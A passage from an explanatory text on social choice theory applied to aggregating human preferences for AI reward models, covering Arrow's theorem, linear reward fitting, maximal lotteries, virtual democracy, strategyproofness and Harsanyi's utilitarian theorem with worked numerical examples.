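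Holding the votes one after another would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order of the votes. If the group first votes between A and C, A wins and then loses to B. If it starts with B and C, C wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order can get any reply chosen by saving it for last.

If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three replies at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 percent, would produce a cycle. Real preferences aren't random, so the actual rate may differ. But an assistant can generate thousands of replies, and a cycle among any three of them would prevent a consistent majority ranking.

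### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. The usual version of the theorem comes from the 1963 edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. It applies when at least two people, but finitely many, rank at least three alternatives. No rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

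| Condition | Requirement | A method that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority rule, used only where cycles can't occur |
| Consistent ranking | If the group ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z | Majority rule, used everywhere |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group | A ranking that the developer fixes in advance |
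| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y | Borda count |
| No dictator | No one person's preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want | Letting one person decide |

Arrow's independence condition has the same name as the property of Luce's choice rule, but Arrow's condition concerns how a group's ranking may change, while Luce's concerns the odds of one person's choices. In the colour example, the Borda count violates Arrow's condition because removing green reverses the group's order of red and blue, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

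Cycles can't occur if people's preferences are *single-peaked*. The alternatives then lie along a line, such as from brief to detailed, and each person likes an alternative less the further it is from their favourite point in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other alternative. If replies differ in warmth as well as detail, there may be no such line.

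The conditions clash because any group that always gets its way contains a smaller group that also does. By unanimity, the first such group is everyone. Suppose one part of the group has Ana's ranking (A, C, B), the rest of the group has Ella's (C, B, A), and anyone outside the group has Finn's (B, A, C). Everyone in the group ranks C above B, so the result must too. If the result also ranks A above B, the people with Ana's ranking have won on that pair against everyone else. Otherwise, the result must rank C above A, and the people with Ella's ranking have done the same on that pair. By independence, the winning part would win on its pair again, whatever people thought of the remaining reply.

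If a group of people can decide the order of one pair of replies, it can decide the order of every pair. Suppose the combined ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group does. The group ranks the replies A, B, C, and everyone else puts B above both A and C. The combined ranking must put A above B because the group decides that pair, and B above C because everyone agrees. It must therefore put A above C, even if everyone else prefers C to A. Similar steps cover the other pairs. We can then keep splitting the group until it contains one person, who is a dictator.

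The theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but not how often this happens. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical guarantees like this one usually cover the worst case and ignore how preferences are distributed in real data. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Rules that also use the size of people's gains and losses can avoid this failure, but they require interpersonal comparisons of those gains and losses.

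### What features change

Arrow's theorem doesn't use any features of the alternatives being ranked. An AI system also has to score replies that nobody has ranked, so it needs a rule that works from the replies' features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call their version of this problem *linear social choice*. In it, each person's ranking comes from a set of weights on the features, and the group's ranking must also come from such a set.

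This requirement excludes most rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three alternatives that score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks them from highest to lowest and a negative weight does the reverse, so no weight can produce the other four rankings. With two features and ten alternatives, weights can produce at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings. The majority's ranking may not be one of them, even if it contains no cycle.

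#### Overruling a unanimous preference

Fitting one set of weights to everyone's choices can even reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose three people have weights of (1, 2), and a fourth has weights of (−1, 0). All four always choose the reply with the higher utility, and they compare every pair of these replies equally often:

| Reply | Detail, warmth | Utility for each of the three | Utility for the fourth | Fitted score |
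|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90, 0.50 | 1.90 | −0.90 | 1.60 |
| Q | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.09 |
| R | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.219 |
| S | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.215 |

Everyone prefers S to R, but the Bradley–Terry model gives R the higher score. The fitted weights are about 1.27 on detail and 0.92 on warmth. S has slightly less detail than R and slightly more warmth, so it would score higher only if warmth had the larger weight. The fit depends mainly on the large differences between the other replies, and the tiny difference between R and S has too little influence to change it.

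Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fitting method that minimises a convex penalty for disagreeing with people's choices, under mild conditions that the Bradley–Terry model meets. Such methods can also overrule a majority. In the example, three of the four people rank the replies P, Q, S, R, and weights of (1, 2) would produce that ranking, but the fitted model doesn't. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the original proof, but say it can be corrected.

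With enough data, a reward model that could score each reply independently would not make this mistake, because the Borda count respects unanimity. The mistake happens because one set of weights has to fit every reply. In this example, as in Ge and colleagues' proof, the two replies are almost identical, so people lose little from the error. But the example shows that a fitted model may not keep the good properties of the voting rule it approximates.

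#### A voting rule for weighted features

Using only the majority's verdict on each pair doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. If no weights can produce the majority's ranking, the rule has to overrule some majority, and the verdicts don't distinguish unanimous majorities from narrow ones.

They propose a rule that also takes account of unanimous preferences. It gives each reply a *Copeland score*, the number of other replies it beats by majority vote. It then fills the group's ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the replies that some set of weights could put there without changing the places already filled or violating a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, A beats two replies, C beats one and B beats none. Ana's weights produce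 the order A, C, B, so that is the group's ranking.

If everyone prefers one reply to another, this rule ranks it higher. The rule also matches the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce that ranking. If the top reply rises in someone's ranking, it stays on top. To apply the rule, developers need to know only which preferences are unanimous and which reply the majority prefers in each pair, and they could estimate both from a sample of comparisons. However, Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's ranking comes from a weighted sum. That might not be true of someone like Dan, who can't use a reply with too little detail.

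Unanimous preferences are also rare among thousands of people. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue that unanimity matters more when the voters are a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one reply is better than another by all three principles, a reward model trained on them should score that reply higher.

More flexible models can provably still fail this test, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their parameters. Linear rewards always pass when the comparisons cover every direction of feature difference evenly and all the differences have the same length.

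Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before fitting. In the example, this puts S back above R, because their differences from the other replies no longer outweigh the small difference between them. Covering all directions evenly is harder when a language model generates the replies. Even then, Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fitted model can overrule a majority.

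#### Exceptions and finer features

Nasipuri and colleagues instead score each reply by adding a separate correction to its weighted sum. They look for the smallest total correction that lets the scores respect unanimity and the majority. If the majority's preferences contain cycles, they drop enough of those preferences to break the cycles but keep all the unanimous ones.

A new reply has no correction, so an assistant can use only the weights. The researchers therefore developed a second method that also penalises each comparison that the weights alone get wrong. On a dataset of real preferences, its weights violated 16 percent fewer majority and unanimous preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same features, though many violations remained.

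Adding features lets a model represent more rankings, but it can also reveal cycles. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three answers in which each beats the next by two to one, in a circle. A model whose features can't distinguish two of the answers has to treat them as equal. Features that distinguish all three remove this limit, but then no set of scores can match every preference, because two-to-one odds require a score gap of log 2 at each step and the gaps around a circle must add up to zero.

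In experiments on preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the error from merging different items fell as the representations became more detailed, while the error from inconsistent preferences rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, if each representation only adds distinctions to the last, a more detailed one can reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows, so the total error couldn't rise with a perfect fit to unlimited data. Any rise must then come from the fitting or from limits on the scores, which makes the result weak evidence for choosing coarse features. Coarse features can also hide a disagreement from the model without resolving it.

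### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When majorities go in a circle, a rule can choose a reply at random instead of breaking the circle arbitrarily. One way to do this, called a *maximal lottery*, is defined by a game in which two players each name a reply without seeing the other's choice. A random member of the population then says which reply is better, and the player who named it wins. A player who uses a maximal lottery to choose replies wins at least half the time, whatever the other player does.

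If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is always to name it, so the lottery picks A every time for the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe. For Ana, Ella and Finn, it gives each reply a one in three chance. The chances are unequal if some majorities are larger than others. Suppose 60 percent prefer A to C, 60 percent prefer C to B and 80 percent prefer B to A. The lottery then chooses C 60 percent of the time and A and B 20 percent each. B's large win over A is a reason to name B, and that makes C a good choice because C beats B.

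*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this game to language models. Developers train a preference model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, without scoring either one. The language model then plays against versions of itself and learns to produce replies that win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution of this game is a maximal lottery. The usual penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

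The result can differ from that of standard RLHF even without a cycle. In the noisy comparisons by Ana, Ben and Chloe, B narrowly beat both other replies. The maximal lottery for those comparisons always chooses B, while the pooled reward model chose C.

#### The guarantee on average utility

Nash learning guarantees the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one anonymous answer per person. That distortion is about β/2 when the Bradley–Terry temperature β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for any choice of comparisons and any starting model, as long as the benchmark is the best result that the penalty allows.

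When that penalty doesn't matter, the argument is short. Compare the lottery with any fixed reply x. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a person prefers the lottery's reply to x is at most

½ + (β/4) × (utility of the lottery's reply) − (σ(β) − ½) × (utility of x).

Here σ is the logistic function, β/4 is the steepest slope of the choice curve, and σ(β) − ½ is how much a full unit of extra utility raises the chance of being chosen above one half. Averaged over everyone, the lottery's chance of winning is at least ½, so the two utility terms together can't be negative. The average utility of x is therefore at most (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) times that of the lottery. When β is 5, this is 1.25 / 0.493, or about 2.5.

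The guarantee depends on noise, because noisy choices contain some information about how strongly people feel. If people always chose the reply with the higher utility, no voting rule, even one that used a lottery, could guarantee a fixed share of the best average utility as the number of replies grew. Using features can also limit the loss. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) presents voting rules whose distortion depends only on the number of features, not on the number of alternatives, as long as everyone's weights have the same total size.

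#### Objections to choosing by lottery

A lottery can give two people different replies to the same question purely by chance. That may be harmless for a joke but is hard to defend for medical or legal advice. In the cycle of Ana, Ella and Finn, the lottery gives each person their least favourite reply a third of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when preferences are cyclic, standard training is no less arbitrary than a lottery. Small accidents of training would give one reply a slightly higher score, and the assistant would favour it even though people don't prefer it overall. A lottery would spread the choice evenly among the replies, and most assistants already choose their words partly at random. They also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries.

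This is a good argument for a lottery among acceptable replies, but not for including a reply that could seriously harm someone. Maximal lotteries also protect minorities less than their name may suggest, because if 51 percent of people prefer one reply to all the others, the lottery selects it every time.

Adding an exact copy of a reply doesn't change the total chance that the lottery picks that reply or one of its copies. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however close the copy is. The method therefore only partly solves the problem of paraphrases.

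### Predicting how people would vote

Asking everyone to vote on each decision is impractical, but a system can predict their votes, an approach called *virtual democracy*. Developers estimate each person's weights from past choices, use those weights to predict how that person would rank the options in a new case, and apply a voting rule to everyone's predicted rankings.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed an early version in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They fitted weights for 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. They averaged everyone's weights into one model in advance so that each decision would take less time. They also proved that, under the kind of noise they assumed, a wide range of voting rules would pick the alternative with the highest average utility.

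Averaging the weights brings back the problem of scale. The average weights of Ana, Ben and Chloe are (0.63, 2.1), which put B first because Chloe's weights are so large. A would win a vote based on their three predicted rankings.

#### Voting rules and prediction errors

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied which voting rules give the same result for predicted rankings as for true ones. They proved that the Borda count is robust to prediction errors if the gaps between scores are large enough, but that rules that always follow a consistent majority ranking are not robust in this way.

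The reason is that predictions are more likely to swap neighbouring alternatives than distant ones. Suppose 60 people rank x just above y, while 40 rank y four places above x. If the predictions swap neighbours 30 percent of the time but never make larger errors, only about 42 of the 100 predicted rankings will put x above y, which reverses a clear majority. Under the Borda count, y leads by 100 points with the true rankings and by about 136 with the predicted ones.

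This gives virtual democracy a reason to use the Borda count despite its dependence on irrelevant alternatives. But the result assumes that errors are unrelated across people and so tend to cancel out. Shrinkage errors all point towards the average. If the model shrinks Chloe's weights strongly enough, it will predict that she ranks the replies C, B, A. A and C would then tie at 4 points, and adding more people like Chloe would repeat the mistake.

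#### A food charity in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues applied virtual democracy to 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers carry donated food to local organisations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but organisations in poorer areas may need it more.

Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own views. Participants compared possible deliveries that differed in features such as travel time and local poverty. They could also write their own scoring rule, then choose either that rule or weights fitted to their answers, whichever represented them better. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings into a list of recommendations for the staff.

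Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also report that the process improved the distribution of food and people's sense that the procedure was fair, and that it helped reveal inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. The study shows that a small community can build and understand such a system. However, its participants had direct experience of the decisions and chose among a manageable number of recipients. An AI assistant serves far more people, on subjects that many of them have never considered.

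Later work has used the same data to study how much the choice of rule matters. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted individual weights to the food charity's data, choices about kidneys, Moral Machine answers and comparisons of chatbot replies from the Community Alignment dataset. People differed mostly in how large their weights were in the food and kidney data, but more often wanted different things in the other two datasets. Voting rules matter more when people want different things, because people who want the same things will vote alike.

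Virtual democracy would differ from holding a vote even if its predictions were perfect, because people who meet to decide a case can hear new arguments and change their minds, while a model can only extrapolate from their past choices.

### False reporting

People who know that their answers will affect the result may answer falsely to influence it. In the Borda count, A wins if Chloe gives her honest ranking of B, C, A. If she instead ranks the replies C, B, A, then A and C tie at 4 points. If the group settles ties by tossing a coin, she has an even chance of getting her second choice instead of her last.

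No ordinary voting rule can always prevent people from gaining by giving a false ranking. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to rules that pick a single winner for every combination of rankings. If at least three alternatives can win and nobody can ever gain by giving a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

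Averaging people's weights makes exaggeration especially easy. The average for Ana, Ben and Chloe puts B first. If Ana claims weights of (20, 0), the average becomes (6.97, 2.1), and A wins. Chloe could respond by claiming a larger weight on warmth.

#### Medians

Using the median for each feature limits this problem. The median weights are 0.9 on detail and 0.3 on warmth, which are both Ben's weights, so A wins. Ana can't move the median by claiming a larger weight on detail, because hers is already above it. She could lower the median by claiming a smaller weight, but that would move it away from what she wants.

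Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues use this idea in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. It is approximately *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain much by answering falsely. Small gains remain possible, partly because a reply combines several features and an annotator may give up one to get more of another.

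Making a method resistant to false answers can worsen its results. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k annotators achieves only about 1/k of the best possible result. With the median, Chloe's weight of 6 would have no more influence than a weight of 0.4.

#### Votes on single questions and random dictators

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a different way around the theorem. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of features and that the assistant always chooses between two replies. For each question, the method records only which reply each person's weights favour, so exaggerating achieves nothing. More votes for a reply never reduce its chance of being chosen, so voting for the reply a person thinks is worse can only hurt that person.

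One version, known as *random dictatorship*, picks a person at random and gives that person's preferred reply. If the group used it to choose among all three replies, A, the favourite of Ana and Ben, would win two thirds of the time, and B, Chloe's favourite, would win the rest. C would never win, even though it is a reasonable compromise.

Random dictatorship can perform very badly when most people have a weak preference and a few have a strong preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its average benefit over a randomly chosen reply can be an arbitrarily small share of the best possible. This pattern didn't arise in their four datasets, so the loss was limited.

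They also find that if an assistant trained with ordinary RLHF chooses between replies with the probabilities that the pooled model predicts, its average effect on each person is the same as if it asked a random annotator each time. Annotators who answer without noise then have no reason to lie. But this depends on the assistant keeping some randomness. Developers usually train assistants to favour high scores much more strongly than that, so the result gives little assurance about released assistants.

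An and Du list resistance to strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field. Annotators paid to compare replies for a product they may never use have little reason to lie, but users have more reason if they know that their reactions will change the assistant they rely on. A group of users could also agree to give the same false answers. A rule that prevents any one person from gaining by a false report doesn't necessarily prevent a group from gaining this way.

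## Adding up utilities and comparing them between people

A voting rule gives Chloe the same influence whether she slightly prefers a warm reply or badly needs one. Adding up utilities can take that difference into account:

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 6 | 6.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 5.74 |

B wins, although Ana and Ben both rank it last. To defend that result, we would need a reason to add utilities and a reason to believe that Chloe's 6 and Ana's 1 are in the same units.

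### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took for granted that well-being should be added up across people. They say the first compelling arguments for this came from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

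Harsanyi's main theorem is about lotteries, such as a 70 percent chance of reply A and a 30 percent chance of reply B. In the version that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out, it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that person, follows expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, from better to worse for the group as a whole, also follows expected utility theory.
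3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The third premise is the *ex ante Pareto* principle. Under expected utility theory, each outcome has a number, which economists call its *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*, and a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting C for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of B. If A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0, then C must have a utility of 0.7.

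Under the theorem's assumptions, overall value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's utility is multiplied by a *welfare weight*, which is separate from that person's preference weights on features.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people, but it works equally well with replies. We consider only Ana and Chloe, and assume for now that they can receive different replies. An outcome has a value of 1 if both get their favourite, 0 if both get their least favourite, a if Ana gets her favourite and Chloe her least favourite, and c if it is the other way round. We also assume that Chloe, like Ana, is indifferent between C and a 70 percent chance of her favourite. We can then work out the value of giving both of them C.

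In one coin toss, heads gives both people C and tails gives both their least favourite. In another, heads gives Ana C and Chloe her least favourite, and tails does the reverse. Each person has the same chance of getting C in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. The value of giving both people C must therefore equal the value of giving C only to Ana plus the value of giving C only to Chloe.

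When Chloe gets her least favourite reply either way, only Ana's preferences matter. Ana is indifferent between C and a 70 percent chance of A, so giving C only to her is worth 0.7a. By the same reasoning, giving C only to Chloe is worth 0.7c. Giving C to both is worth 0.7a + 0.7c, a weighted sum of their utilities.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The premises require a and c to be positive and add up to 1, but they don't determine their values. If Ana and Chloe must receive the same reply, A is worth a, B is worth c and C is worth 0.7. A is best if Ana's welfare weight is above 0.7, B is best if it is below 0.3, and C is best in between.

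Giving everyone equal weight requires a further premise. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that without such a premise Harsanyi established only a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) get the same result from a condition of anonymity. But applying either condition requires knowing when Ana and Chloe are equally well off.

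The proof also assumes that people can get different replies, which Harsanyi didn't state at first. The theorem still holds if everyone must get the same reply, but the welfare weights may not be unique. For example, Ben's utility is always 0.9 times Ana's plus 0.05 times Chloe's, so we could divide his welfare weight between Ana and Chloe without changing any overall ranking.

#### Objections to the premises

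Suppose A and B are equally good overall. By the second premise, tossing a coin between them is no better than always sending A, even though the coin gives Ana and Chloe an equal chance of getting what they want. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss can be better because it is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if a fair chance matters to people, the description of each outcome should include whether they had one.

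The Pareto principle is also less convincing if people misjudge the odds. Ana and Chloe might both accept a gamble because each wrongly expects to win it. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that the theorem applies only when probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them, and that it rules out goods infinitely more valuable than others. The theorem therefore can't accommodate someone who would never trade any honesty for warmth.

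### Whether the sum measures well-being

Amartya Sen and later John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. They objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank lotteries, and that nothing in the theorem shows these utilities are proportional to well-being.

In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, utility is the square root of well-being. Suppose two people can have five units of well-being each, or one can have ten and the other none. Total well-being is the same either way, but the utilities add up to 4.47 in the equal case and 3.16 in the unequal one, so the sum favours equality. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

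Harsanyi's defenders can link utility to well-being by assuming that a lottery is as good for someone as its average well-being. Utility and well-being then differ only in their units and zero point. But this makes a coin toss that either doubles a person's well-being or reduces it to zero exactly as good as keeping what they have, which few people would accept. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for the assumption. They argue that impartiality requires the same attitude to risk to be correct for everyone, and that risk neutrality is the least arbitrary one to require. However, an attitude to risk can be simple and symmetrical without being correct.

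Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so there was no independent quantity for him to confuse with utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the idea with boxes in a warehouse. We can see which box is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height, twice the volume or twice the area of one face. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale that lotteries provide.

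Sen thought people could judge the size of their gains by introspection, without considering lotteries. Researchers can also ask people how many years in a given state would be as good as one year in a better state, or whether going from x to y is a bigger improvement than going from z to w. If these methods disagree, that supports Greaves's claim that the scale is indeterminate. The choice of scale would then determine how much priority the worse off get, so choosing the lottery scale would need an ethical defence as well as a linguistic one.

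The dispute continues. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory but maintains their objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) answer it formally by strengthening the theorem's assumptions.

### Fitted utilities are not lottery utilities

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the target for training. But the theorem requires utilities based on people's rankings of lotteries, while a reward model learns from their choices between definite replies.

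Even one person's utilities can differ depending on whether we fit them to her choices or measure them with lotteries. Ana's fitted utility for C is 0.7, which reflects how often she picks it over A and over B. But suppose she would give up a guaranteed C only for a lottery with at least a 90 percent chance of A, because she hates the risk of getting B. Her lottery utility for C is then 0.9. Both numbers describe her correctly, since the fitted utility depends on how often she wavers and the lottery utility on how she feels about risk.

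Developers could find out how often this happens by asking people to choose between a guaranteed reply and a gamble. Without that evidence, anyone who uses the theorem to justify adding fitted utilities must also assume that the two scales match.

### How the scale picks the winner

Even if the two scales match for each person, the sum depends on how one person's units compare with another's. Keep Ana's and Ben's weights fixed and change only the size of Chloe's weight on warmth:

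| Chloe's weight on warmth | Reply with the highest sum |
|---|---|
| Below 0.51 | A |
| Between 0.51 and 4.13 | C |
| Above 4.13 | B |

Chloe ranks the replies in the same order throughout, but adding raw weights gives her more influence if she answers more consistently.

Changing Ana's consistency has a similar effect. If the noise in her answers halved, her fitted weights would double to (2, 0). The sums would then be 2.9 for A, 6.3 for B and 6.44 for C, so C would replace B even though nobody's tastes had changed. When developers add up fitted weights, whose values prevail therefore depends partly on the scale of each person's weights, which is a by-product of the statistical fit.

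Developers can't avoid comparing people's utilities by leaving the comparison unstated. Harsanyi compared this to uncertainty, where a rational person acts as if they had assigned probabilities, even with little evidence. Similarly, if developers aim for the highest sum of utilities and send C, they act as if Chloe's weight on warmth were between 0.51 and 4.13.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

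In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people" by any scientific test. He was criticising a popular argument for taxing the rich, which assumed that an extra pound gives a rich person less satisfaction than a poor one. Two economists who disagree about which of two goods a man prefers can ask him or watch what he buys, but neither method would show whether he gets more satisfaction from his income than his neighbour does.

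Robbins imagined someone who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste. He wrote that we might find this hateful but couldn't refute it. He also thought our own assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction was a convention, which we could defend on ethical or practical grounds but not scientific ones.

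Robbins therefore allowed comparisons as long as people admit that they are value judgements. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod very slender. By his argument, developers who count Chloe's 6 as six times Ana's 1 are making a value judgement and have to take responsibility for it.

#### Imagining another person's position

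Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that we compare different people's utilities all the time. For example, someone with a spare concert ticket usually considers which friend would enjoy it most. Such judgements can still be meaningful even though they are often wrong.

Harsanyi's method is to imagine being in the other person's position, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To judge how bad a cold reply is for Chloe, Ana should ask how much she would mind it if she had Chloe's upbringing, experiences and temperament. He assumed that the same psychological laws explain everyone's satisfaction, so differences between people come from differences in these characteristics. If we knew the laws, we could calculate each person's utility on one scale.

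We don't know these laws, as Harsanyi admitted, so each observer has to use a personal estimate. Robbins's objection applies again, because two observers who imagine Chloe's position differently have no agreed way to settle who is right. The assumption of common laws is plausible for pain and hunger, which have similar causes in everyone, but it helps less with a taste for warmth in written text.

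Harsanyi also accepted that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, if a group claims to love an esoteric form of abstract art that does not move him, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. They may matter more for an AI assistant, because people ask it about religion, art and grief, and those people often come from cultures unlike its developers' own.

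#### Counting noticeable differences

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth to defend comparing utilities between people. Edgeworth's unit of utility is the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, and each such increase counts equally, no matter who has it.

Adding raw Bradley–Terry utilities resembles this method. When two replies differ by one unit of utility, a person picks the better one 73 percent of the time, so the sum treats differences that people detect equally reliably as equally important. This is probably the best argument for leaving Chloe's 6 unchanged.

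But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that counting noticeable steps credits a more sensitive person with a larger gain from the same improvement. The problem is worse for choices between replies, because a person who notices a difference may not benefit from it. A professional editor may reliably detect small changes in tone without caring much about any of them.

### Giving everyone an equal say

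Another approach gives up on comparing benefits and gives each person's utilities the same spread before adding them.

#### Equal ranges

The simplest version gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. For the three readers it gives:

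| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

C now wins, and would win whether Chloe's weight on warmth were 1, 6 or 600. The rule still uses more than people's rankings, because its result depends on C being close to A for Ben and less close for Ana.

However, the result depends on which other options are available. Suppose the assistant could also send a hostile reply D, with no detail and a warmth of −2. Its utility is 0 for Ana, −0.6 for Ben and −12 for Chloe, so nobody prefers it to any other reply. The rescaled utilities become:

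| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 2.56 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now beats C. Chloe's range has tripled from 6 to 18, so her differences between A, B and C count a third as much as before. Ana finds D no worse than B, so her differences still count as much as before. Chloe loses influence over the choice between good replies because she would suffer most from a terrible one. Anyone who controls the list of options could exploit this by adding a reply that nobody wants.

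A developer could prevent this by fixing a broad list of replies in advance. But the worst replies on the list would still affect how much influence each person has, and a language model can write almost anything, including D. The developer's choice of replies would therefore partly determine whose preferences count most.

People can still gain by answering falsely. Chloe can't increase her influence by exaggerating all her weights, but Ana can misreport how strongly she prefers some options to others. If D isn't an option and Ana claims that C is as bad for her as B, the sum for C falls to 1.6 and A wins.

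#### Equal variances

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that equalising the variance of people's utilities across the options is a more plausible way to give them equal say than equalising the range. Suppose one person's utilities for five replies are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and another's are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their ranges are equal, but the second person's utilities have a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large, so that person affects more of the choices. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation removes that advantage.

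Equalizing variances doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant options. If each person's utilities also average zero, C has the highest sum among the original three replies, at 1.23 against 0.50 for A. Adding D again makes A the winner, by 2.27 to 2.09. Adding paraphrases of existing replies can also change the variance, though it leaves the range unchanged.

Both methods also ignore differences in how much is at stake. If Ana would be mildly pleased by a detailed reply and Chloe is recently bereaved, giving them an equal say treats a small convenience as equal to a serious need. The best argument for an equal say is the political one that, if nobody can measure stakes reliably, it may be fairer than letting developers guess. Elections likewise don't give extra votes to people who care more.

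### What each rule has to know

Sen classified ethical theories by the information they need. His classification is useful here because fitted weights omit some of that information, and which omissions matter depends on the rule used to combine people's values.

The *worst-off rule* ranks outcomes by the utility of the person who does worst in each. It is a utility-based version of a principle that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for judging economic institutions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The *product rule* multiplies people's gains over a baseline. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for two people bargaining, where the baseline is what each would get if they failed to agree.

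| Rule | What it needs to compare | Changes that don't affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | The size of one person's gain with another's loss | Adding a different constant to each person's utilities |
| Worst-off | Who is worse off than whom | Any change that keeps everyone's utility levels in the same order |
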